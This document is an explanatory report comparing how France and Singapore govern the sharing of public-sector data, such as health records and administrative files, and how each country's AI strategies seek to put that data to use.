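# Public-Sector Data Sharing and AI Policy in France and Singapore

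## Kinds of public data, ways of sharing it, and the two countries' basic rules

Public-sector data sharing is the reuse of records that the state holds about its residents, either by other parts of the state or by outside researchers, companies and charities. Governments collect these records for purposes such as assessing tax, paying benefits, reimbursing medicines and placing children in schools, and people rarely have a choice about providing them. Since the late 2010s, many governments have also come to see the records as training data for artificial intelligence, because machine-learning systems need large numbers of examples.

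France and Singapore both took that view early, under very different laws. France applies the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, to both ministries and companies, and an independent data protection authority, the CNIL, supervises both. In Singapore, the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA) covers private organisations, while public agencies (ministries, statutory boards and other state bodies) follow the Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018 (PSGA) and the government's own internal rules.

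### What public agencies hold, and why developers want it

A tax office holds the declared income of nearly every earner, and a school system holds each child's marks and attendance. France's national health data system, the SNDS, consists mainly of health insurance claims and hospital records. A private company could gather similar data only on its own customers, who select themselves. Users of a fitness app are probably healthier than non-users, so a model trained on their data may work badly for everybody else. Compulsory records have much less of this problem because they include people who would never have volunteered.

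The records also cover long periods. People who enter a public health insurance system at birth usually stay in it until they die, so if their files are kept and can be linked, a researcher looking for side effects that take years to appear can connect a prescription at thirty with an illness at fifty.

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples labelled with the right answer. Developers often pay people to supply these labels, but administrative records already contain many of them. For example, to predict which patients will need a hospital bed, a developer needs past patients' histories and a record of whether each one went into hospital, which hospital bills provide. Such labels are reliable for what the agency needed to know and less reliable for anything else. An insurance claim shows that the insurer paid for a medicine, but not that the patient took it.

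Much of this material is already digital. Jasmin Lau, a minister of state, told Singapore's Parliament that about 99% of government transactions are digital from start to end (Lau, 2026, *Opening Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau*).

### Four ways of sharing

Open data is data that an agency publishes for anyone to reuse. Health Data Hub is the French public body that receives requests for health data. Its guide *Données anonymes en santé* (2025) gives an example of data that can safely be published this way, a table showing how many patients in each age band received a given drug in a given quarter. The guide's suggested uses include population statistics, data competitions and reproducing other scientists' studies. Some administrative information in France must be anonymised before release, as *Les difficultés du procédé d'anonymisation des données* (2022) notes, so open data tends to be coarse.

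Sharing between agencies keeps the data inside government. Singapore's standard example is automatic payments. Lower-income workers receive salary top-ups from the Workfare Income Supplement Scheme, and households receive vouchers and rebates, without having to apply. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments To Public Sector (Governance) Act To Better Serve Singaporeans* (2026), data sharing allows some of these schemes to identify and pay the people who qualify.

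Controlled access is a middle option between publishing data and keeping it secret. It gives a named team detailed records for a named project, subject to conditions. A French hospital group that wants to train a model on prescription histories would apply to the Health Data Hub, which also provides a platform for analysing the records.

Governments share data with contractors or partners that deliver services on the state's behalf. Singapore's Ministry of Social and Family Development works with SG Enable, a disability agency, and with charities that visit disabled people at home. Lau told Parliament that, because of doubts about the legal basis for sharing, the charities had received only addresses, with nothing about a person's disability or needs, so families had to explain their situation again to each visitor.

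France relies most on open data and controlled access, but its agencies also exchange records with one another. Singapore publishes open data too, but relies most on sharing between agencies. In January 2026, its Parliament voted to extend the legal framework for this sharing to approved outside partners. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill allowing public sector agencies to share data* (2026), a law firm's note from that month, reported that the change would take effect at a later date.

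Because of this difference in emphasis, the French routes can rely on techniques that hide identity, while much of Singapore's sharing has to protect people by controlling who sees the data and punishing misuse. A researcher studying side effects doesn't need patients' names, but an agency paying out a voucher or a charity making a home visit needs to know who the recipient is.

### One record in three forms

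How far a record identifies someone decides which rules apply to it. Take an invented patient, Claire Morel, who collects a prescription in Lyon.

| Form | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Personal data | Claire Morel, 14 March 1987, 8 rue des Lilas, Lyon; drug A, 6 February 2025 |
| Pseudonymised data | Patient K7Q20M, March 1987; drug A, 6 February 2025 |
| Anonymised data | Drug A, ages 30–39, first quarter of 2025: 214 patients |

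Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An identification number, location data or a set of physical or social details can be enough to identify someone without a name. Singapore's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (PDPA) similarly covers data, true or false, about an individual who can be identified from the data alone or in combination with other information that the organisation has or is likely to have (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012).

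Pseudonymised data replaces the name and other direct identifiers with a code. Article 4(5) of the GDPR requires the agency to store the key, the additional information that links each code to a person, separately and under technical and organisational protection. The code makes the file useful for research because it stays the same from row to row. In the Health Data Hub's sample, one code appears beside drug A in January and drug B in May, so an analyst can follow a single patient through the year. This consistency is also a weakness, because a neighbour who knows Claire's month of birth and the day she went to the pharmacy might pick out her row without the key, and would then learn every other drug listed under her code, K7Q20M. Working out whom a pseudonymised or anonymised record describes is called re-identification.

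Because pseudonymisation is reversible, French guidance such as *L'anonymisation et la pseudonymisation*, from Enssib, the national school for librarians, treats pseudonymised data as personal data still subject to the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since qualified that view in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments and passed some of them, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for every recipient, since a recipient may have no realistic way of identifying anyone. It also held that the Board's duty to inform people depended on the Board's own position when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The judgment interpreted the GDPR's counterpart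 for EU institutions. If the same reasoning applies to the GDPR, Claire's coded row is personal data for the insurer that holds the key, and its status for a company that receives it depends on what that company could find out.

White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the European Commission had proposed going further by changing the definition itself, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The member states refused and kept the existing wording in their negotiating position. In its March comments, collected in the Council of the European Union's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France had welcomed the decision to keep the current definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position when the member states announced theirs.

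Anonymised data should no longer allow anyone to identify the people behind it, and it falls outside both the GDPR and the PDPA, but it is hard to know when a file meets that standard. Singapore's regulator for private organisations, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), asks whether any "serious possibility" remains that someone could identify an individual by combining the file with other information the recipient has or is likely to have. The answer depends on who receives the file as well as on what it contains. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a lawyers' guide, lists restricted circulation and recipients without special knowledge of the individuals among the things that lower the risk. It adds that the PDPC urges caution with very sensitive records, such as those of people with HIV, even when the risk falls below the threshold. Small counts are riskier than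 large ones, because a count of one patient in a village could reveal a good deal about that person to the neighbours.

Official vocabulary differs between the two countries. The PSGA makes it an offence for officials to re-identify "anonymised information" without authority. Section 8, which the Commonwealth's *Public Sector Governance Act* reproduces, defines the term as information in "anonymised or de-identified form". That wording seems broad enough to cover Claire's coded row, so a ministry in Singapore could probably call a file anonymised when a French ministry would have to handle it as personal data.

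### Secondary use and purpose limitation

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one for which the agency collected it. Claire's insurer recorded her prescription to reimburse her, so training a model on that record to detect drug side effects is a secondary use. So is nearly every use of public records for AI. Secondary uses can also be simpler. In 2023 Singapore's Ministry of Education wanted to use parents' contact details from school admissions to survey them about its policies. According to Lau, officials spent an extra month checking whether they could do so.

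The GDPR restricts such reuse through purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process it further in a way incompatible with them. Under the same article, further processing for scientific research, statistics or archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible, provided safeguards are in place. For other reuse without consent or a specific law behind it, Article 6(4) lists factors to weigh, including the link between the old and new purposes, the relationship between the person and the organisation, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation.

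Under that test, using Claire's record to study side effects would fairly easily count as compatible, though health data needs a further justification under Article 9. Using it to decide whether to give her a loan would almost certainly fail the test. However, a national parliament can pass a law authorising an otherwise incompatible use, if the measure is necessary and proportionate to certain public objectives.

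Singapore's purpose limitation rule allows private organisations to use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, but public agencies follow different rules. Smart Nation's *Government Personal Data Protection Policies* (2020), a published statement of the government's internal rules, permits an agency to collect or use personal data for any of the purposes in section 4 of the PSGA, as well as on other grounds such as legal authorisation. The section 4 purposes are broad government aims, such as making policies and services more efficient, including through data analytics. Singapore's test therefore starts from what the government is now trying to achieve, rather than from the agency's original reason for collecting the data, as in Europe.

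### Whom the laws bind

The GDPR applies to the state because its definition of a "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data, includes a "public authority, agency or other body" (Article 4(7)). A French ministry therefore owes people the same basic duties as a private company. The CNIL is the independent supervisory authority that the regulation requires each member state to have. Article 2 excludes some state activity, notably the work of the police and prosecutors against crime, and anything outside the scope of EU law.

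Under the GDPR, the French state can process personal data without consent if it has one of the five other legal grounds in Article 6. One of these covers tasks carried out in the public interest or in the exercise of official authority, and it requires a basis in law. This is the natural ground for a tax office or a public hospital. Public authorities cannot rely on their own "legitimate interests", a ground companies often use, when performing their tasks.

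Section 4(1)(c) of Singapore's PDPA exempts public agencies from Parts 3, 4, 5, 6, 6A and 6B, which contain the Act's main duties on consent, access, correction, security and breach notification. Section 2 defines "public agency" to include the government (with its ministries and departments), tribunals, and any statutory body that the minister names in the official gazette. A patient can use the Act to request a copy of her data from a private clinic, but not from a ministry. Individuals who misuse personal data held by an agency can still commit offences under the PDPA.

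Instead of those duties, agencies follow the PSGA, in force since 1 April 2018 according to Singapore Statutes Online's *Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018* (2018), and a government instruction manual on information technology. The official reason, given in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government's personal data protection laws and policies*, is that the public expects government agencies to deliver services jointly but does not expect this of separate companies. Huang's *S'pore data protection law should include govt* (2012), published the month after Parliament passed the data protection law, reported the case for including public agencies. Complaints about agencies also follow a separate route, with PDPC's website directing them to the agency's own service manager or to a government platform for reporting data incidents.

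### Main dates, 2012–2026

- **October 2012:** Singapore's Parliament passes the PDPA.
- **2 July 2014:** The PDPA's main duties for private organisations take effect.
- **27 April 2016:** The European Union adopts the GDPR.
- **March 2018:** President Emmanuel Macron presents France's national AI strategy.
- **1 April 2018:** Singapore's PSGA takes effect.
- **25 May 2018:** The GDPR begins to apply.
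- **July 2019:** A French law provides for the Health Data Hub.
- **4 September 2025:** The Court of Justice of the European Union rules on pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB*.
- **12 January 2026:** Singapore's Parliament passes the PSGA amendment on sharing with external partners.
- **21 October 2026:** EU member states announce a negotiating position that keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data.

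## Why the two governments want public data used for AI

France and Singapore both want AI developers to make more use of public records, but for different reasons. Since 2018, French governments have mainly argued that American and Chinese companies gathered the world's data first, and that a country that cannot compete with them will end up depending on foreign technology on foreign terms. Singapore's governments put more emphasis on the country's size. A city-state of about six million people cannot outspend the large powers, so it presents itself as a good place to develop and test AI, partly because it can offer well-organised data.

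### The Villani report

In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of Parliament, to draft an AI strategy for France. Villani's report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018), came out six months later. Its longest part opens with data policy, because he meant that policy to support all his other recommendations.

He started from machine learning's need for examples, which he illustrated with language. Software at the time handled English better than French, and it translated French into English better than into Thai because far fewer French–Thai texts existed. Translation tools had improved partly thanks to the multilingual documents that international organisations publish, an early case of public bodies' documents being used for AI.

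A few companies held the largest collections of examples. Villani named Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft in the United States and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi in China. He cited a study in which the big American platforms received almost 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites in France over one month. Russia and China had kept most of their users' data at home, which he attributed to deliberate government policy. Europe had not, and he feared that it would become one of the "digital colonies" of the United States and China.

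Villani wanted data to circulate and did not want a European Google. Using a dataset does not deplete it, and the organisation that collects it is often not the one best placed to use it. A motorway operator's cameras, for example, could supply footage for training driverless cars. Yet about 90% of the businesses in a 2017 EU-funded study said they did not share data with other businesses.

Villani asked the state to go first by speeding up the publication of its own data. This would build on the 2016 Law for a Digital Republic, which had made open publication the default for French administrations. He wanted everyone to have free use by 2019 of the public data already available on weather, farming, transport, energy, biodiversity, climate, waste, land ownership and the energy performance of buildings. More sensitive environmental data would be open only for particular purposes.

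Companies would be next to share their data, mostly through persuasion. Officials would introduce firms that hold data to start-ups that want it, and the economy ministry would work with the CNIL on guides and standard contracts. One of Villani's models was the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which combines passenger figures from competing airlines and gives the resulting statistics to all of them for planning. He thought carmakers, for example, needed something similar. Each manufacturer was training its own driverless models and had to collect about a year of driving data to cover the seasons, and a scenario recorded in Paris was of little use in Mumbai. If manufacturers pooled their scenarios, each could test its cars on situations it had never encountered.

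In some cases the state would compel companies to open their data. French law already required this of holders of public-service concessions and of the companies that run state-owned gas and electricity networks, under a category called data of public interest. Villani suggested adding other data, such as readings from household electricity meters and the positions and speeds of ride-hailing drivers. In 2015 an official inquiry under Laurent Cytermann had doubted the case for a general duty of this kind, because no single definition of public interest would fit every industry, compulsion could infringe the freedom to run a business, and the internet giants might benefit most. Villani largely accepted these objections. He called a general regime "neither entirely possible nor wholly desirable" and proposed to proceed case by case, with access sometimes for public authorities alone and sometimes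 for everyone.

He concentrated the whole effort on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. All four matter to the general interest, and he thought France had strengths to build on in each and that firms could not organise themselves without the state. Each sector would get a shared platform giving researchers, companies and public authorities secure access to data, software and computing power. Each would also get "sandboxes", trial arrangements in which regulators temporarily relax some rules and help participants meet the others.

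If the problem is that Google and its peers have too much data, publishing the state's data for everyone does not solve it, because they keep what they have and are better equipped than a start-up in Toulouse to use whatever is published. Cytermann's worry about company data applies equally to open data from ministries. Villani's best answer is the sector platform, because the state can decide whom to admit and on what terms. He also expected the next contest to depend on specialised industrial data, where France had expertise, and noted that small datasets can give good results when developers pair them with a suitable model.

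The case for using public data in AI has held up better for narrow systems than for general-purpose language models. The general-purpose models of the 2020s learned largely from text on the public web, which large companies could collect without government help, so government data matters little for them. It still matters a good deal for narrower systems that need records such as hospital bills or tax returns, which nobody can collect from the web.

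### What became of the plan in France

President Macron adopted much of the report within weeks, and a 2019 law created the health platform as the Health Data Hub. Much less seems to have happened with company data. *Dix ans après* (numerique.gouv.fr), the state digital directorate's account of an October 2026 conference, reports the view of Valérie Peugeot, who helped prepare the 2016 law. She thought that open publication had changed habits inside the administration but that some resources, notably data of general interest, remained underused.

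The later phases of the strategy covered much besides data. In the French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press kit, ministers compared the strategy to a rocket launch. The first phase, ignition, built up research. The second spread AI through the economy, and the third, orbit, is to spread it through society as a whole.

France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), was less impressed by the second phase. It found that the government had launched the phase without a prior evaluation, then changed its priorities, budget and timetable, partly because public money was short and partly to pay for generative AI, which it had not planned for before ChatGPT. The state programmed 1.1 billion euros for 2023–2025, a third less than it had first announced, and had used 35% of the credits by 30 June 2025. French AI announcements are therefore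 a poor guide to French AI spending.

In March 2024 a commission led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, delivered *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, a report the government had ordered the previous autumn. Its main criticism on data was that France still required prior authorisation for much research on health data, although the GDPR had generally replaced prior permission with a duty on each organisation to show that it complies. The commission recommended abolishing some of these authorisations, shortening the time the CNIL takes to answer, and adding innovation to the CNIL's mandate. It also proposed a technical platform to connect AI developers with the institutions that hold France's cultural heritage in digital form. This proposal repeats Villani's earlier point that a model trained on little French text will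 write French less well and have less information about France.

Villani had presented Europe's high standards of protection as an advantage in the AI race. The commission also wanted to keep them, but thought the way France applied them slowed down French researchers. The two views are compatible, because a strict rule can be worth keeping even if permission takes too long to get. But they lead to different reforms, since Villani's view implies that the state should focus on getting data from companies, while the commission's implies that it should start with its own forms and deadlines.

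In July 2025 the French health ministry published a strategy on AI and health data for 2025–2028, which treats better access to records as a precondition for medical AI. The ministry wants to turn scattered sources into a national stock of reusable data, shorten the process for getting access, and tell patients more about who reuses their records. It is also preparing for the European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation that will require holders of health data to make it available for research and other approved purposes, mostly from March 2029. France will therefore have to open health records more widely regardless of national policy, and the strategy mainly affects how well prepared it will be.

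### The June 2026 package

On 16 June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another 655 million euros for AI and a new public data platform. The platform is meant to make demographic, economic, geographic and administrative data easier to use for researchers, local authorities, entrepreneurs and the whole administration, according to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain"* (2026). Clubic's *L'État dévoile comment il compte utiliser l'IA pour simplifier tous vos courriers* (2026) reports that the platform is part of a government plan called "Notre IA" ("Our AI"). Most headlines covered another part of the plan, a shared AI assistant for officials.

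ABC Color's *Francia invertirá 655 millones de euros adicionales en IA hasta 2030* (2026) reported that the extra money runs to 2030. It comes through France 2030, the state's investment programme, and will pay for infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industrial sectors. Xinhua gives no separate sum for the data platform. Stanciuc (2026), in *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*, read the figure as a top-up to a wider push that includes roughly 109 billion euros of private investment that France announced at the 2025 Paris AI summit. Spread evenly to the end of 2030, the 655 million euros comes to a little under 150 million a year, less than half the annual amount planned in the second phase of the strategy.

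The 655 million is hard to find in the state's accounts. In June, replying to a question from the deputy Balanant (2026), the government told Parliament that the prime minister's announcements would be a matter for the following year's budget. Boero (2026) wrote in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* that the 2027 budget bill, published on 1 October, had no article on AI and did not clearly show the sum. The money may be included in France 2030's general credits, so the government has not necessarily dropped it. Still, given what the auditors found about the previous phase, it would be rash to count it as spent.

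The platform still appears to be a plan. In June, Digi.no's *Frankrike med milliardinvestering* reported that the government would create it in the coming years, and there was no clear sign by early December 2026 that it had opened. Its planned contents are known only from the four broad categories in the announcement, which did not list datasets.

Some of that material is probably public already. The state's digital directorate, DINUM, runs France's national open data portal, data.gouv.fr. One of its representatives told deputies at the Assemblée nationale that it also acts as the state's chief data officer. Such portals usually contain population figures, maps and economic statistics. If the new platform mostly gathers these in one place, its main benefit will be convenience, though that may be what users lack. At the October conference, Walter Arnaud, the head of DINUM, argued that publishing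 more data was no longer the main task. He said the state now had to find out what data it held, improve and document it, keep it up to date, and make existing projects more coherent before launching new ones. According to the summary of the day on numerique.gouv.fr, AI makes data quality more strategic than before.

The fourth category, administrative data, could mean lists of schools and town halls or files about individuals. Lecornu's announcement, as reported, does not specify which. The GDPR would apply in full to files about individuals, and a platform open to entrepreneurs could offer them only after real anonymisation or under controlled access.

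A decree of 26 November 2026 turns DINUM, the platform's likely operator, into Ariane, a new authority for the state's AI and digital systems, from 1 January 2027. According to SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the decree, Ariane will be able to make its shared tools compulsory for ministries, with only temporary and justified exemptions. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* lists preventing waste among Ariane's aims. If the government gives Ariane the data platform, which would be logical, the same power might let it require ministries to use the platform. Ministries would still have to be willing, or under some other legal duty, to put their data on it.

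### Singapore's strategies of 2019 and 2023

In November 2019 Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat launched Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, whose goal was to make the country a leader in developing and deploying AI in important sectors by 2030. It centred on five national projects: planning freight movements, improving municipal services, predicting and managing chronic disease, adapting lessons to each pupil, and automating border clearance.

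Most of these depend on records that the state or public institutions hold, such as patients' files, pupils' work, residents' complaints about their neighbourhoods and travellers' details at the border. The government was therefore a main customer for the AI as well as the source of much of the data, and it had less need than Villani to persuade anyone to share. It did need a way to combine datasets from different agencies and sectors, so the strategy included "data architecture" as a supporting element, meaning quick and secure access to good data from across sectors.

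Villani started by asking which data might help create an industry that France lacked, while Singapore's planners asked what AI could do about queues, bills and chronic illness. Singapore's approach makes it easier to tell whether a project has worked, for example by checking whether a queue got shorter. It also tends to keep data inside government, because the agency with the problem usually holds the records too.

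The second strategy, of December 2023, was broader. Its slogan was AI "for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World", and data was one of its ten areas for action, which the government calls enablers. According to a later government summary, Singapore had recognised that it should make more datasets available while investing in trusted ways of sharing them and in privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without seeing the underlying records. One action in the strategy was to "unlock Government data" for uses that serve the public good. Another idea was to study a data concierge, presumably a service to help people outside government find out what data agencies hold and how to get it.

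France's Health Data Hub was already something like a concierge for health records. A single desk helps researchers who want to link school results with health records but may not know which agencies hold the data, who can approve access, or what format the files are in. Such a desk can't remove the legal doubts that had left Singapore's disability charities with only addresses.

### The 2026 update and the National AI Council

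On 20 May 2026 Singapore's government published an update to the 2023 strategy. Its chapter on data does not mention a concierge, but cites the PSGA amendment on sharing with outside partners, due to take effect in the second half of the year. The government seems to have concluded that legal doubt was the larger obstacle, or at least the one it could remove first.

The update also changes the aim. The government writes that "the data challenge today is not just about making more datasets available", and it now wants the right data for particular uses, with safeguards. Arnaud told his audience in Paris something similar five months later. Both governments spent years counting datasets and now care more about whether people can use them.

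In Singapore, the uses for public data come from four national AI missions, which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced with the 2026 budget. The four sectors they cover produced about 40% of the country's economic output in 2025.

| Mission | What the government wants AI to do | What it says Singapore can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | Shorten product development, improve processes and supply chains | A varied industrial base, protection of intellectual property, stable rules |
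| Financial services | Fight financial crime, build money-management tools, improve cross-border payments | Sound regulation and a rich body of financial and payments data |
| Connectivity | Manage air traffic, run the port, steer the flow of goods and passengers | An integrated transport system and rich operational data |
| Healthcare | Support diagnosis and clinical decisions, predict demand, guide patients | An integrated public health system and records that follow patients over years |

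The health mission draws most directly on compulsory public records. Payments data belongs largely to banks and payment companies, and transport data is split between public agencies and operators. The Singapore government therefore faces the question that occupied Villani, which is how to get useful data out of companies. Its approach is gentler than his, promising "trusted access" that respects "legitimate commercial interests" without proposing to compel anyone to share data.

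Singapore also plans a new system for research data under its Research, Innovation and Enterprise programme. The system would give researchers timely and safe access to publicly funded research datasets and to "real-world data" from the public sector, which usually means records from ordinary operations such as hospital visits. AI Singapore, the national research programme, will extend its library of Southeast Asian language data to other languages that have few open datasets, starting with languages of the Global South.

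The government expects using public data for AI to bring benefits through a feedback loop, in which better data improves models, better models make applications more useful, and the people who use those applications generate more data. This is plausible for a bank's fraud detector, which learns from each new fraud. It is less obviously true of public services, where an application can be popular without producing anything a developer could learn from, and where not everyone wants more data about residents.

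Singapore's government set up the National AI Council in February 2026, with the prime minister as chair, to coordinate the effort. The council's tasks are to build deep AI capabilities, speed up adoption across the economy, make Singapore a leading centre for AI and oversee the four missions. It has no stated role in the update in deciding which agency releases which dataset. Its influence on data is more likely to come from its chair, since a ministry that is slow to share would have to explain itself to the prime minister. France has no obvious equivalent. Villani had proposed an interministerial coordinator with around thirty specialists, and Ariane's formal powers concern the state's own digital tools.

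The council was three months old when the update appeared, so most of what the government lists as delivered since 2023 came before the council existed. More than 70 leading companies have opened AI centres in Singapore, and over 73,000 public officers use the government's AI assistant each month. On data, the list covers nine trials of privacy-enhancing technologies in finance, healthcare and advertising, a technical guide to synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones), support for research on trust, and the datasets behind two Southeast Asian language models, now free for others to use.

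These achievements are real, but few of them gave anyone new access to government records. The 2023 action was to unlock government data, and two and a half years later its main result was a change in the law that had not yet taken effect. France announced its data platform the following month, also without a date. Despite the talk of a race, neither state had moved quickly to share its records.

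### Who builds the AI, who gets the data, and within what limits

French documents repeatedly raise the nationality of technology suppliers. Villani's examples of growing dependence included an agreement between the education ministry and Microsoft and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from Palantir, an American company. He wanted public buyers to be able to prefer European suppliers where competition was clearly unbalanced. Eight years later, in September 2026, two ministers signed a pact with French software and cybersecurity industry groups to speed up the state's use of "sovereign" products, meaning those under French or European control, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. The policy is less strict than the word "sovereign" suggests, since the investors behind the 109 billion euros of private money included the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian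 firm Brookfield.

Singapore lists similar arrangements among its successes. The government built its public service chatbot with OpenAI and ran programmes for start-ups with Google, Amazon, NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft. It welcomes the research laboratories of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and expects Amazon's cloud business to invest 23.5 billion Singapore dollars by 2028. It pays for its own models where the market neglects its needs, as with Southeast Asian languages, but it developed those with foreign laboratories too. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, acknowledges in the update that AI raises hard questions of sovereignty. Her government tries to be useful to everyone, which is probably the only option for a country of its size. France has a larger market and the EU behind it, so it can at least try to rely less on foreign companies.

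France and Singapore name almost the same intended recipients for public data. Villani's platforms were for researchers, companies and public authorities. The June 2026 platform adds local authorities, and Singapore's update lists agencies, researchers and companies. They differ in who gets priority. Villani wanted ecological data for researchers and European companies, and he opposed trade agreements that would guarantee the free flow of data out of the EU. He regarded the Privacy Shield, the agreement that then covered transfers to the United States, as a stopgap with too many grey areas, and the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in 2020. Singapore's update sets no preference by nationality and invites the world's leading AI companies to work on the country's problems.

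Villani had much more to say about limits, partly because he was writing a parliamentary report and not a progress report. He defended the GDPR, which was about to apply, as an industrial asset as well as a protection. He argued that Facebook, Amazon and Google would have found Europe harder to enter if the regulation had existed twenty years earlier. That is doubtful, because small European rivals would also have had to pay for compliance, with far less money. His other safeguards do not depend on this claim. He proposed certified public experts who could audit algorithms and the databases behind them, an assessment of discrimination risks modelled on the GDPR's privacy assessments, and an independent ethics committee. He also warned that someone would have to budget for anonymising personal data before release.

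Singapore's update lists privacy and security as conditions of access. It also describes a layered approach to governing AI, in which the government tests voluntary frameworks and guidance for each sector before it considers legislation. The government is now assessing whether Singapore needs a general AI law. These measures mostly concern how AI systems behave once they exist. The limits on the data come from the laws and internal rules on sharing, which the update does not change.

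Neither government puts much emphasis on individual choice. Villani came closest. The GDPR gives people a right to data portability, which lets them transfer data they have given one service to another, and he imagined research institutes appealing for such data as hospitals appeal for blood. A mayor could ask residents for their travel histories to improve traffic. People would give knowingly and keep control of their data. But Article 20 of the GDPR limits the right to data processed by consent or under a contract, and excludes data that an authority processes for a task in the public interest. The right therefore covers data held by a fitness app or a bank, but generally not data held by the tax office or a public hospital.

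## How France opens its data and grants access to health records

Data portability seldom covers compulsory records, so French statutes determine who else may use them. The rules depend mainly on how much a dataset reveals about individuals. Agencies should publish non-identifying data online for everyone, while data about individuals stays closed unless a law opens it to particular users for particular reasons. Health records have the most elaborate access procedure, which is also the most important one for medical AI.

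### What agencies must publish

Until 2016, French agencies mostly released documents only on request. The Law for a Digital Republic requires administrations with more than fifty staff to publish by default, except local authorities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants. The requirement took effect in stages, which the government described in a reply to the deputy Balanant. From 7 April 2017, agencies had to post any document they had already released to someone on request, and from 7 October 2017, the documents in their registers of public information. From 7 October 2018, they also had to publish databases they update regularly and any data of economic, social, health or environmental interest. All of it must be in an open format that others can easily reuse.

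That last category is broad, and agencies apply it to their own data. A file on bus punctuality is clearly of social interest, but the transport office decides whether it counts, and outsiders may not know the file exists.

Reuse is normally free of charge, a principle that OpenDataFrance's *Ouvrir les données* traces to a law of December 2015. Reusers must credit the source and respect the licence, which agencies can pick from a short official list. A company can therefore train a commercial model on published tables without paying or asking permission.

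The bill that the Assemblée nationale (2016) debated made publication subject to two articles of the administrative code, and the final law kept both limits. One article protects matters such as defence, foreign policy and public security. The other reserves certain documents for the people they concern, to protect private life, medical confidentiality and business secrets. La Gazette's *Ce que la loi « Lemaire » change pour les collectivités territoriales* (2017) also lists as exempt any documents whose release would threaten people's safety or the security of government computer systems. The duty to publish covers only documents that already exist in electronic form, so agencies do not have to scan paper archives.

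Files about people must normally be anonymised before publication, but a decree lists some kinds of document that may go online with names in them. *Quelles sont les obligations ?*, a guide from the national portal data.gouv.fr, mentions documents about the organisation of the administration, business and cultural life, and the regulated professions. A directory of licensed professionals, for example, would be of little use without names.

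In its reply to Balanant, the government conceded that France had not yet met its legal target of open data by default, but did not say how large the gap was. Anyone who knows which missing dataset they want can request it, complain to the independent commission on access to administrative documents if the agency refuses, and then go to court.

Open data is only part of the 2016 law. La Gazette also describes a system that gives a limited group of users secure access to data the public sector produces. Health records have their own version of this system under separate legislation.

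### What the SNDS contains

Besides insurance claims and hospital records, the SNDS holds several smaller databases. Health Data Hub's *Simplified reference framework MR-008* (2026), a toolkit for companies, lists causes of death, data on disability, and the Covid-19 vaccination and testing databases.

France Assos Santé, the national federation of patients' associations, reports in its position paper *Évaluation éthique et scientifique du partage des données de santé* (2026) that the SNDS covers nearly 69 million people and has more than 3,000 variables. The database grows each year by about 1.2 billion claim forms, 11 million hospital stays and 500 million medical procedures. Denmark and Finland have had population-wide health registers for decades, though each country's registers cover about six million people, so the federation overstates the case when it says it believes that no other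 European country, and perhaps no country anywhere, has a research database covering its whole population.

The SNDS holds pseudonymised records that contain no names or addresses. According to French Business Law, a site that reproduces the Public Health Code, the records include each patient's sex, month and year of birth, commune of residence and a finer location code. They also show whether the patient has a recognised long-term illness or an occupational disease. For patients who have died, they give the date, place and causes of death, along with the patient's occupation and family situation at the time.

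The claims show that Claire had a blood test but generally not its result. Results, scans and doctors' notes stay in hospitals, some of which have built their own data warehouses for research. One of the largest covers 20 million patients and 1.44 billion laboratory results. Each warehouse's ethics and science committee reviews the projects that use it.

### The Health Data Hub and the uses the law allows

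Article 41 of a law of 24 July 2019 provided for the Health Data Hub, and the government formally created it on 30 November that year, according to Assemblée nationale records. It replaced an older institute for health data. Its French name is now Plateforme des données de santé, but many documents still use the English name.

The Hub is a public interest group, a legal form that lets the state share control with other bodies. Its 56 members include insurance funds, hospitals, researchers, patients' associations and companies. Plateforme des données de santé's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) reports that the Hub had a budget of 20.6 million euros for the year, from health insurance spending, and more than 110 staff. The Hub was supporting 233 research projects, 59 of them with industrial partners. Its chair, Gérard Raymond, also chairs France Assos Santé, the patients' federation, which criticises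 French data policy.

The Hub runs its analysis platform, helps applicants with their files and provides the secretariat for the committee that reviews them, but it does not grant authorisations under the full procedure. It is also building a collection of other medical databases to link with the SNDS. Ministerial orders of 2022 and 2025 list 22 of them, on subjects such as rare diseases, emergency care and kidney cancer. By law, the Hub is jointly responsible for the SNDS with the national health insurance fund (CNAM), which extracts the records.

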